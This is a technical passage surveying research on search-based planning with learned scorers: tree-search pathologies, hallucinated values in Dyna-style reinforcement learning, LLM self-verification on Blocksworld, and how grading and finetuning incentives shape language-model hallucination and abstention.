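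The experiments were small, and none involved long mathematical reasoning or planning. On sequences of balanced brackets, VGB achieved combinations of accuracy and variety that no competing method beat on both measures. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB came closer than the simple sampler to the right mix of lengths, but the two did about equally well on the mix of data types and the number of distinct cases. The gains mostly required extra computation.

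### How accurate must a scorer be before tree search pays?

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) controlled the scorer's accuracy by calculating a correct score between 0 and 1 from the known answers, then reversing it at random in a chosen share of cases, so that 0.9 became 0.1. CodeLlama-13B, an open model from 2023, wrote database queries and short Python programs for school mathematics. The researchers compared best-of-N with a form of tree search that scores a step by completing the program from that point.

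When the scorer was 80% accurate or less, tree search consistently did worse than best-of-N. At 90%, its results rose sharply and it began to do better than best-of-N. With a perfect scorer, it got 76.2% of the queries right on Spider, a standard set of database questions, compared with 71.0% for best-of-N. Its leads on a harder query set and on mathematics were not statistically significant. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

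The way it scored steps may explain why it needed such accuracy. It gave each step the highest score among that step's completions, so one overrated completion could make a bad step look good. If all five of a step's completions are wrong and the scorer errs independently on each one, at least one gets a high score 67% of the time when the scorer is 80% accurate, and 41% of the time when it is 90% accurate.

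Real scorers at the time rarely made tree search worthwhile. Chen and colleagues trained a version of CodeLlama-13B to judge queries and also gave it the results of running them. On Spider, it scored the correct query higher in 88.5% of pairs. Best-of-N with this scorer got 70.3% right, while tree search got 67.5%. In 17 of the 28 cases where only best-of-N succeeded, the scorer had rated a wrong program above a correct one. Once a wrong partial program had a high score, the search hardly explored anything else.

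The 90% threshold is not a general rule, because the simulated errors were random, whereas a real scorer tends to repeat its mistakes on similar programs. Longer solutions would also give the scorer more chances to make a damaging error. Current models judge short programs much better than the tested models did, but a system that plans over hundreds of steps might need a more accurate scorer than one that writes a short query.

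### Does Monte Carlo tree search avoid the problem?

Monte Carlo tree search does not discard branches permanently. In its most common form, called UCT, it repeats four operations:

1. Starting from the root, follow the most promising branch at each fork until reaching a new position.
2. Add that position to the tree.
3. Estimate its value, often by completing the answer from there.
4. Update the average value and the visit count of every position along the path.

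In step 1, it picks the branch with the highest value of

Q + c√(log n / m)

where Q is the branch's average value so far, n is the number of visits to the fork, m is the number of visits to the branch, and c controls how much the search explores. Suppose branch A averages 0.7 after 50 visits and branch B averages 0.4 after 5. With c = 1, A gets 0.98 and B gets 1.30, so the search returns to B despite its lower average. An unlucky early score can therefore be corrected. The search of Chen and colleagues lacked this bonus for neglected branches and always extended the partial program with the highest score.

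*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) cites a 2006 proof that UCT eventually finds the best action, though later work showed this can take extremely long in the worst case. The proof assumes that the values reflect the real goal. If a learned scorer consistently overrates some finished solutions, revisiting branches only makes the search more certain to find those solutions.

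Cinquin and colleagues compared these methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the generator.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best of 8, ranked by the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search, better of two versions | 71.9% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% |
| Always extend the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree | 46.0% |
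| Coverage of 8 samples | 79.8% |

Monte Carlo tree search and beam search did not differ significantly from best-of-N in the number of problems solved, but they generated far more text. Monte Carlo tree search used only the scores of finished solutions, which are the most reliable, and so avoided much of the harm from bad early scores. This may be why it ranked best among the tree searches. The study covers one generator and one scorer, although Cinquin and colleagues expect similar results from scorers with the same weaknesses.

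### When looking further ahead led to worse moves

Game researchers had found a related problem around 1980. A chess program using minimax search looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards, assuming that each player picks their best move. Deeper search usually improves play, but Dana Nau and others studied artificial board-splitting games in which it made minimax choose worse moves, an effect known as game-tree pathology.

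Working backwards can magnify errors, because each player's choice depends on the highest or lowest score. Suppose a player has ten moves that all lose, and the scorer independently mislabels each as a win 10% of the time. It will then label at least one of them a win 65% of the time.

Nguyen and Ramanujan summarise later work by Nau and colleagues, who found that the effect is strongest under these conditions:

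- Players have many moves to choose from.
- Nearby positions have unrelated values.
- The scorer distinguishes only a few levels of quality.

Real games seldom meet all these conditions, because neighbouring positions usually have similar values. The effect does occur in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013, first presented in 1985), Abramson tested another condition and found that the effect appeared when the scorer recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, and disappeared when it could recognise them at various levels.

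Monte Carlo tree search can also get worse with more computation. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated artificial games in which they controlled the chance that a move other than the best would turn a won position into a lost one. When this chance was 100%, the UCT search algorithm chose worse moves with a larger search budget, whatever the other settings. At 90%, this happened mainly when there were many possible moves and the search explored widely, and at 50% it almost never happened.

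They prove that this can happen even if every position's score is perfect. When the search explores too evenly, it averages over many good and bad continuations of each move. Deep in the tree, the share of winning positions becomes nearly the same whether the first move was right or wrong, so the averages no longer distinguish the two. In 40% to 50% of the chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move lost the advantage. They did not test whether UCT gets worse in chess. Unlike chess, a search for a proof or a plan usually has no opponent, but other researchers have also seen deeper search do harm in single-agent problems, including pathfinding.

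## Why do planners choose plans that cannot be carried out?

A chess program contains the rules of chess, so every sequence of moves it considers is legal. Many planners have no such rules. Some learn from experience to predict what each action will do, and others are language models that write a plan from a description of the task. Both can produce a plan that includes a step that can't happen, and the scorer may rate that plan above one that works.

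### A high value behind a wall

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. For every action in every state (every situation it can be in), it keeps a value, an estimate of the reward still to come. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by a factor γ, slightly below 1. After each action, a common method called Q-learning moves that action's value towards

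reward + γ × (highest action value in the next state)

Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, adds planning to learning from real experience. The agent learns a model of its surroundings and, between real actions, learns from the next states the model predicts in the same way it learns from real ones. It therefore needs less real experience, but a predicted state may not exist.

Suppose a corridor has six cells in a row, with a wall to the left of cell 1 and a reward of 1 for reaching cell 6. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and every cell's value starts at 1, since high starting values encourage an agent to explore. The model has learned that moving left lowers the agent's position by one. It applies this rule everywhere, so from cell 1 it predicts a move to cell 0, which is inside the wall and still has its starting value of 1.

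| Cell | Value of heading for the reward | Value of heading for cell 0 | Agent moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.90 | Left, into the wall |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.81 | Left |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.73 | Right |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.66 | Right |

An agent that starts in cell 1 or 2 ends up pushing against the wall. Each bump leaves it in cell 1. This real experience lowers the value of moving left, but the next simulated update raises that value again. With equal numbers of real and simulated updates, the value settles at about 0.82, which is still too high. The value of cell 0 never changes because the agent can't go there.

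If cell 0's value had started at 0, the same prediction error would have done no harm here. As with the optimiser's curse, a planner that follows the highest value tends to choose overrated states. In other cases, a value that is too low can also do harm by steering the agent away from a good action. The agent then never tries that action, so it gets no experience that would correct the error.

### The hallucinated value hypothesis

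Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024) call such values hallucinated in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*. The term also covers the values of states that exist but that the agent has rarely visited, since these are almost as arbitrary. They build on *Hallucinating Value*, a 2020 paper by Jafferjee and others, and hypothesize that planning interferes with learning when it updates the values of real states towards the values of simulated ones.

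They tested this in BorderWorld, a 42-by-42 grid with a reward at the centre and a border that the agent can't enter. They gave the agent a model that was perfect except that it predicted moves into the border, and they started all values at 1. They compared several ways of planning with this model. A forward model predicts what follows a state, so the agent updates a real state towards an imagined one. A backward model predicts what could have come before a state, so the agent can update the imagined state towards the real one.

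The three methods that updated the values of real states towards those of simulated states improved a little at first, then stopped improving. After 100,000 steps, they assigned high values to cells along the border, although the only reward was at the centre. The two methods that never made such updates collected far more reward.

The researchers had deliberately introduced both the error and the high starting values, so they also tested the methods on three standard tasks with models learned from data. On Catcher and Puddleworld, the three vulnerable methods did worse than plain Q-learning, which does no planning. On the third task, balancing a pole on a cart, two of these methods did better than Q-learning. One of the protected methods also did worse than Q-learning on Puddleworld, probably because it spread information about rewards too slowly. The best method both avoided hallucinated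 values and spread reward information quickly, so its lead on the standard tasks doesn't show how much each advantage contributed.

When the researchers let the models keep learning during the task, the vulnerable methods still generally did worse than the best protected one, even though an agent that pursues an imaginary state collects the experience that would correct the model there.

### Targets that don't exist and targets that are out of reach

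Other planners choose a target, such as a place to reach next, and then work out how to get there. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of infeasible target. A permanently infeasible target isn't a possible state, like the invented express in the travel example. A temporarily infeasible target is a real state that the agent can't reach from where it is now, like a real train that left ten minutes ago.

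Their test game shows why the second kind is easy to miss. The agent must cross a field of lava to find a sword and a shield, which it needs to defeat a monster and can't drop. Once it has the sword, it can't reach any position without the sword, even one it was in a minute earlier. A check that tests only whether a target looks like a real position in the game would still accept these positions.

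Zhao and colleagues trained a feasibility evaluator, a separate network that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a target. It learns from a simple rule. If the agent moves from state s to state s′, then

steps from s = 1 + steps from s′

The count of steps left to reach the target is zero when the agent gets there and infinite if the episode ends somewhere else. For an impossible target, the count never reaches zero, so each update pushes the estimate higher. The evaluator outputs probabilities for different numbers of steps, so it works with planners that look different distances ahead. A Dyna agent, for example, needs a predicted next state to be one step away, and it skips the update if the evaluator gives that almost no probability.

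The choice of training examples matters as much as the rule. Developers usually train such networks by pairing a state with a target state from the same episode. The agent has reached every one of these targets, so the network gets no examples of impossible targets and may rate them as close. Zhao and colleagues took half of their pairs from single episodes. For another quarter, they used targets from other episodes of the same task, including positions the agent can no longer get back to. For the last quarter, they used targets proposed by the planner's own generator, including states that don't exist.

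Plans with infeasible targets became less common when the evaluator was added to three existing planners in small grid worlds, with 20 runs of each version. The two planners that choose targets also did better on new layouts, and the third, a Dyna agent, learned values closer to the correct ones.

Skipper, the planner that gained a better grasp of the sword game, used a generator that produced nonexistent targets about 3% of the time and unreachable ones about 5% of the time. Even these low rates can cause serious problems for a planner that needs a chain of targets. If each target has an 8% chance of being infeasible, a chain of five contains at least one bad target 34% of the time, before the planner has selected anything. LEAP, a planner of this type, failed so often on the full-sized game that the researchers had to use a smaller one to get results they could interpret.

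The evaluator is itself a learned scorer and can be wrong about unfamiliar targets. Zhao and colleagues adapted it to DreamerV2, a much larger agent, but lacked the computing power to obtain results. No one has yet shown how well the method works outside grid worlds where the true distances are known.

### Which errors in a model matter?

A model can have many errors that don't affect the plan. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) varied the size of a model's errors separately from which parts of the state they affected. Their agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six matter to the task, such as the agent's position and whether it has the key, and the other six describe distractions such as a wandering object. Starting with a perfect model, they added varying amounts of random noise to one group or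 the other.

| Model | Total error | Error on the numbers that matter | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise on distractions only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise mostly on what matters | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |

The last two models have almost the same total error. Across 55 models, the rank correlation between total error and success was only −0.25, compared with −0.84 for error on the numbers that matter.

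This planner ignores the distractions by design, so errors in predicting them could not have made its plans worse. A planner that works from camera images might respond to irrelevant details, so errors in those details could affect its choices. The experiment still shows that total error can be a poor guide to plan quality when only part of a prediction affects the decision.

Relevant errors did more harm when the planner looked further ahead. The planner looks up the value of each predicted position by rounding it to the nearest cell, so an error of less than half a cell has no effect. But each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors add up. With noise of 0.35 cells per step, and ignoring walls, the predicted position is in the wrong row about 15% of the time after one step and 48% after four, and the planner then uses the wrong cell's value.

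Whether a detail matters also depends on the task. In the first task, one colour was only a distraction. In the second, it determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a deadly hazard. A model with noise on that colour reached the goal 97% of the time in the first task but 82% in the second.

Models trained on data sometimes failed in ways that neither measure caught. One learned from 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. When the agent picked it up, the model gave "carrying the key" a value of 0.19 instead of 1, too low to open the door in the simulation. Every imagined route through the door therefore failed, so the planner passed over a good plan and the agent never reached the goal. Another model had the lowest error on the numbers that matter, yet succeeded only 4% of the time. Wang and colleagues recommend checking rare but decisive events separately,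 because such events hardly affect an average.

### Does a stronger optimiser exploit the model more?

A planner that improves its plan by following the model's gradients might be especially likely to find the model's mistakes. Gradients indicate which small changes to each action would raise the predicted reward, including changes that raise it only because the model is wrong. A planner that draws random action sequences and keeps the best doesn't use this information.

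*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) compares the two approaches on a simulated robot that has to reach goals without touching hazards. The planners used a model learned from recorded data and could not collect more. The gradient-based planner approximates the model around its current plan to get a simpler problem, solves that problem exactly, and repeats. In the main version, it starts from a plan found by sampling.

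Every planner overestimated the reward it would receive, by about 2.1 to 2.2 when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.4 to 2.6 when planning 30 steps ahead. The gradient-based planner with a sampled start overestimated no more than the sampling planners, within the margin of error. Without a sampled start, it overestimated the most of any planner at 20 and 30 steps, but the least at 10.

Younger attributes the shared optimism to the way the model estimates rewards beyond the planning horizon. The model's training favoured the better outcomes in the data, which the planners did not always achieve. If this raised every plan's score equally, it would not change which plan a planner chose. The averages don't rule out that some plans were overrated more than others, but they are not evidence that the gradient-based search was better at finding those plans.

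Most of the planners' collisions with hazards happened because the robot acted on a plan that had failed the safety check in the model, not because the model had missed a hazard. The model included a learned estimate of the distance to the nearest hazard, and between 93% and 98% of each planner's collisions came shortly after a plan that failed the check. When no plan passed, the robot carried out a failing one because it had no fallback, such as stopping. After plans that did pass, a collision followed only about once in 2,000 steps.

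These results cover two simple navigation tasks with one trained model per setting. They are evidence that gradient-based planning need not exploit a model's errors more than sampling does, but a robot with many joints would give an optimiser far more ways to find those errors.

### A written plan that fails at its third step

Language models usually plan by writing out the steps, without a separate model that predicts the result of each one. Researchers often test their planning on Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. Every action has preconditions, which must be true before the action, and effects, which are true afterwards. For instance, the hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and the block is on the table with nothing on top of it.

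Suppose block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A model proposes this plan:

| Step | Action | Are the preconditions met? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up B | Yes | The hand holds B |
| 2 | Stack B on C | Yes | B is on C, and the hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up A | No, because C is on A | |
| 4 | Stack A on B | Not reached | |

The plan looks right because steps 2 and 4 match the tower in the goal. To find the mistake, a reader has to remember at step 3 that C is still on A. A valid plan first moves C from A to the table, then continues with the same four steps.

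A plan validator starts from the initial state, checks each action's preconditions before applying its effects, and then compares the final state with the goal. One validator, VAL, works on any task written in PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems.

### Can a language model check its own plans?

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) asked GPT-4, then the leading model, to solve 100 Blocksworld problems. In one version, GPT-4 checked its own plans, explained any errors and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In another, the plan validator VAL checked the plans.

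| Method | Valid final plans out of 100 | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 checks its own plans | 55 | 3.5 |
| VAL checks the plans | 88 | 4.2 |

In the self-checking version, 55 of the final plans were valid, and GPT-4 accepted 54 of them. It also accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans, so 41% of the plans it approved could not be carried out.

The share of invalid plans accepted, 84%, overstates how often GPT-4 accepted an invalid plan in a single check. The loop ended as soon as GPT-4 accepted a plan, so the count includes every wrong plan it accepted but leaves out most of those it rejected. The average of 3.5 rounds implies that it checked nearly 350 plans, so its false acceptance rate per plan could have been as low as 13%. But even a moderate error rate can let many invalid plans through when the system keeps trying until one is accepted.

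A larger study, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld, a disguised version of Blocksworld, colouring the points of a graph, and a puzzle that combines four numbers to make 24. In almost all of these, GPT-4 got fewer answers right when it checked and revised its own answers in a loop than when it made a single attempt. It often rejected a correct answer, and the loop then replaced it with a wrong one.

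For an algorithm, checking an answer to a problem like graph colouring is easier than finding one, because it only has to confirm that no two connected points have the same colour. This was partly why people hoped language models could check their own answers. Stechly and colleagues argue that checking need not be easier for language models, which may be recalling similar text instead of running such an algorithm. Their argument is weaker for newer models that reason at length and can work through a check step by step.

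External checkers improved the results in every domain, mostly by providing a reliable verdict rather than detailed criticism. Stechly and colleagues kept most or all of the gain when they removed all feedback and repeated the original question until a checker accepted the answer. In the earlier Blocksworld study, the model produced valid plans for 37 of 50 problems when it received only a verdict from VAL, and for 43 when it was also told the first error. That difference is too small to show whether naming the error helped.

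### The LLM-Modulo loop and its limits

Stechly and colleagues recommend LLM-Modulo systems, in which a language model proposes plans and external programs check them. If a plan fails, the system sends the result back to the language model, usually with the first unmet precondition, and prompts it for another plan. The system outputs a plan only if it passes the check. In the Blocksworld test with VAL, GPT-4 failed on 12 of the 100 problems, but VAL would not have approved any of its invalid plans.

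The loop still depends on the generator. If GPT-4 had an independent 40% chance of success on every attempt at every problem, 15 attempts would have solved more than 99.9% of them. The 12 failures suggest that its chance was much lower on some problems, or that it repeated its mistakes.

The checker guarantees only that a plan is valid under the formal description of the task. The Blocksworld rules don't include weight, so VAL would accept a plan to lift a block that is too heavy for the robot. The description can also contain errors, as with Belmont station in the travel example, and the goal may be incomplete. If a traveller has to be home by ten but the formal goal omits this, a plan that gets them home at midnight is still valid.

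Blocksworld has a handful of rules that people have checked for decades, but a business trip or a software project may depend on hundreds of conditions, many of them unwritten. Developers can ask a language model to write the checks, but *VerifierBench* found that some of these checks may reject everything.

### Plans for impossible tasks

Some tasks have no valid plan, such as stacking blocks so that A is on B, B is on C and C is on A. A validator would reject every plan for this goal, but it checks one plan at a time, so it can't tell whether a valid one exists. When the loop runs out of attempts, the task may be impossible or the generator may have missed the solution. Younger notes the same problem in planners that sample action sequences, which can't tell whether no safe plan exists or they need more samples.

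Proving that a task is impossible requires a different kind of program, such as a classical planner. Three blocks can stand in only 13 arrangements, so a classical planner can check all of them and confirm that none meets the goal. The number of arrangements grows very quickly with more blocks, and the proof holds only if the task description is accurate.

Early reasoning models were much better at solving possible tasks than at identifying impossible ones. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved nearly all of the ordinary Blocksworld problems. When they changed the goals to make problems unsolvable, it identified only about a quarter of them as unsolvable, and for more than half it gave a full plan that could not work.

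Reasoning models have since become much better planners. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp reported in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a strong classical planner. GPT-5 did worse when they replaced the names of objects and actions with meaningless ones, a change that doesn't affect a classical planner. In the 2026 travel tests by Qi and colleagues, GPT-5.6 still broke opening-hours or travel-time rules on about one task in seven. Neither result measures how often current models admit that a task has no solution, and o1-preview's record shows that being good at solving tasks doesn't guarantee that a model will do so.

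## Why do such systems answer confidently when they have no correct answer?

Plain best-of-N always returns an answer, even when none of its candidates is correct, whereas a loop with a sound validator can reject them all. A candidate that reads "I don't know" helps only if the scorer ranks it first.

### When every candidate is wrong

A system that samples candidate answers until a verifier accepts one can abstain if none is accepted, but this is unlikely when it samples many candidates. Suppose a question has no correct answer and the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers. If its errors are independent, the verifier accepts at least one of 10 candidates with probability 18%, one of 50 with probability 64%, and one of 200 with probability 98%. To keep this risk at 5% with 200 candidates, it could accept only about one in 3,900 wrong answers.

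In the next table, the same verifier checks answers to 100 questions, ten of which have no correct answer. On the other 90, each sample has a 30% chance of being correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers.

| Candidates | Correct answers | Wrong answers, answerable questions | Wrong answers, unanswerable questions | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 74.2 |
| 10 | 82.5 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 11.4 |
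| 200 | 85.6 | 4.4 | 9.8 | 0.2 |

Going from 10 candidates to 200 adds three correct answers and eight wrong ones. Nearly all of the added wrong answers are to the ten unanswerable questions, so a benchmark with only answerable questions would not reveal this problem. On the other 90 questions, using 200 candidates raises the share of correct answers from 92% to 95% and hardly changes the share of wrong ones.

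The wrong answer that the search selects also tends to look convincing. When all candidates are equally wrong, their scores differ only because of the scorer's errors, so the search picks the one with the features the scorer overrates, such as fluent wording, plausible detail or a confident tone. If the scorer was trained on people's preferences, the same features will probably impress the user.

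A score that is calibrated on average can still be misleading when a question has no correct answer. A score is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers that score 0.9 are correct. Suppose a verifier gives 0.9 to 270 of 300 correct answers and 30 of 700 wrong ones. The score of 0.9 is calibrated on these answers, but 4.3% of the wrong answers received it. If wrong answers receive it at the same rate on a question with no correct answer, there is an 89% chance that at least one of 50 candidates scores 0.9, and that candidate is certain to be wrong. Calibration fails here because it was measured on a mix of correct and wrong answers, whereas every candidate for this question is wrong.

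### Wrong answers without any search

A language model can also make up an answer in a single attempt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

The paper traces such errors to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the text of a very large collection. Errors arise there even if every statement in the collection is true. To show this, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with judging them. In their judging task, half of the statements are valid ones from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random from a set E of plausible errors. Any language model can do this task if it rates a statement valid whenever it gives that statement a probability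 above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

error rate of the model's own statements ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. To get δ, add up the probabilities of all statements rated valid, once according to the model and once according to the real text, and take the difference. The proof needs three steps:

1. The model wrongly rates some errors valid. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so their share of E is no larger than the total probability with which the model writes them.
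2. The model wrongly rates some valid statements invalid. Their share of the real text is at most δ more than the total probability that the model gives to everything it rates invalid. Valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E| to that total, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and errors make up the rest.
3. The misclassification rate is the average of these two shares. Twice the rate is therefore at most the model's error rate plus |V|/|E| plus δ.

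Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text. One date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as invalid. It therefore misclassifies all the valid statements, which are half of the test. Since δ is zero here, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The true rate is 364/365, which is almost the same.

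Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if scaling up the probabilities of statements rated valid would bring the model closer to the real text, training would already have done so. The result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else, though it would be a poor model of language.

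A pretrained model invents arbitrary facts more often when its training text mentions a larger share of such facts only once. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studied an earlier version of this problem, and the later paper extends the result to questions and to "I don't know" answers. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument uses Alan Turing's estimate that the share of items seen once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. The exact bound subtracts several terms, so it is informative only for large collections. In the birthday example, with 100 million facts and δ equal to zero, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 18%.

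When a system lacks a fact, such as a person's birthday, a large enough set of candidates will include the right answer, but a scorer that has no better information can't pick it out. Looking the fact up in an outside source can help.

Other errors come from a poor method, and extra computation can fix some of these. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Language models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes it hard to count letters without spelling the word out. Models also repeat false statements from their training text, and they can fail on questions unlike anything in that text. Selection does not cause these errors, but a search can still pick them when its scorer misses them.

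### Grading that gives nothing for "I don't know"

Later training stages remove some errors, such as popular misconceptions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing persists because developers compare models on benchmarks that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being correct scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

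A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*. It gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets over three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

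They propose deducting points for errors and stating this rule in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points, an answer with probability p of being correct earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L). The value that Stroebl and colleagues assigned to wrong answers leads to the same condition. With a penalty of 3 points, the confidence threshold is 0.75, and a guess with a 30% chance of being correct earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, compared with 0 for abstaining.

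| Chance of being correct | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The 2026 experiment gave 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for an error, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3. It tested four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered twice and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, it returned the first, and otherwise it abstained.

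Under ordinary grading, with no rule in the prompt, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have left it out. When the prompt stated the rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, though for zero the researchers changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers instead of ever abstaining.

### How much does grading explain?

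The experiment shows that a stated penalty would favour a more cautious system. It doesn't show that models trained under such a penalty would hallucinate less, because Kalai and colleagues tested only existing models.

Telling the models the rule was also not enough to stop them from answering too often. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the safeguard, all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct.

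A defender of the account could reply that one sentence in a prompt can't undo years of development that rewarded these models for guessing. Kalai and colleagues reprint older data on GPT-4 that offers some support for this. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning. A model may therefore have the information it needs to abstain but not use it. But a four-way choice is much simpler than a factual question with thousands of possible answers, where the model may have no good estimate of its own reliability.

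The account also explains guesses better than it explains their confident tone. A grader who accepts "30 September" would often accept "probably 30 September" too, so a model could add a caveat and still get the point for a lucky guess. Some other pressure, perhaps from people's preference for confident answers, must explain why so many wrong answers have no caveat.

A single penalty treats all errors alike, although inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing a lift's weight limit. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but argue that even an arbitrary penalty is fair if the prompt states it, and that a model that does well across several penalties can adapt to the stakes.

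### Training on answerable questions only

Training can discourage abstention more directly than benchmarks do. In reinforcement finetuning, a model writes answers to problems, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how this affects refusals by finetuning four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. The prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but every problem had an answer, so this reply never earned a reward.

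After the finetuning, all four models refused unanswerable questions less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on a set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%. The largest reported drops were more than 80%.

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned the reward. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, create these by removing information from ordinary problems or making it vague. The table compares finetuning with and without the replacements.

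| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | School maths correct | 2023 AMC competition correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

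Three of the models learned to refuse most unanswerable questions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused far more of them than it had before any finetuning. The smallest model learned this only when 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. Accuracy on the AMC problems dropped by 3 to 10 points, but there are only 40 AMC problems, so these figures are imprecise.

The new reward still doesn't penalise wrong answers. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 70% of the time when an answer exists, and let u be the probability that none exists. Answering scores 0.7(1 − u) on average and refusing scores u, so refusing is better only if u is above 41%. If the problem clearly has an answer, even a guess with a 1% chance of success scores better on average than a refusal. This training therefore teaches a model to recognise broken questions, but doesn't reward it for admitting that it can't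 solve a sound one. The factual test could not separate these abilities because it contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every question would have scored 100%.

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also rewarded refusals on answerable questions. A short answer earned 1 point if correct and 0 if wrong, and a refusal earned 0.1, so guessing had a higher expected score than refusing only if the chance of being correct was above 10%. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that Qwen3-4B answered wrongly dropped from 70.6% to 5.0% in one version of the training and 13.0% in another. The share it answered correctly fell from 2.7% to 0.7% and 1.8%, respectively.

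When the trained model answered a SimpleQA question, it was right only about 12% of the time in either version. That is above 10%, so the reward did little to encourage more refusals. A higher reward for refusing would presumably have made the model refuse more often, but also made it more likely to withhold correct answers.

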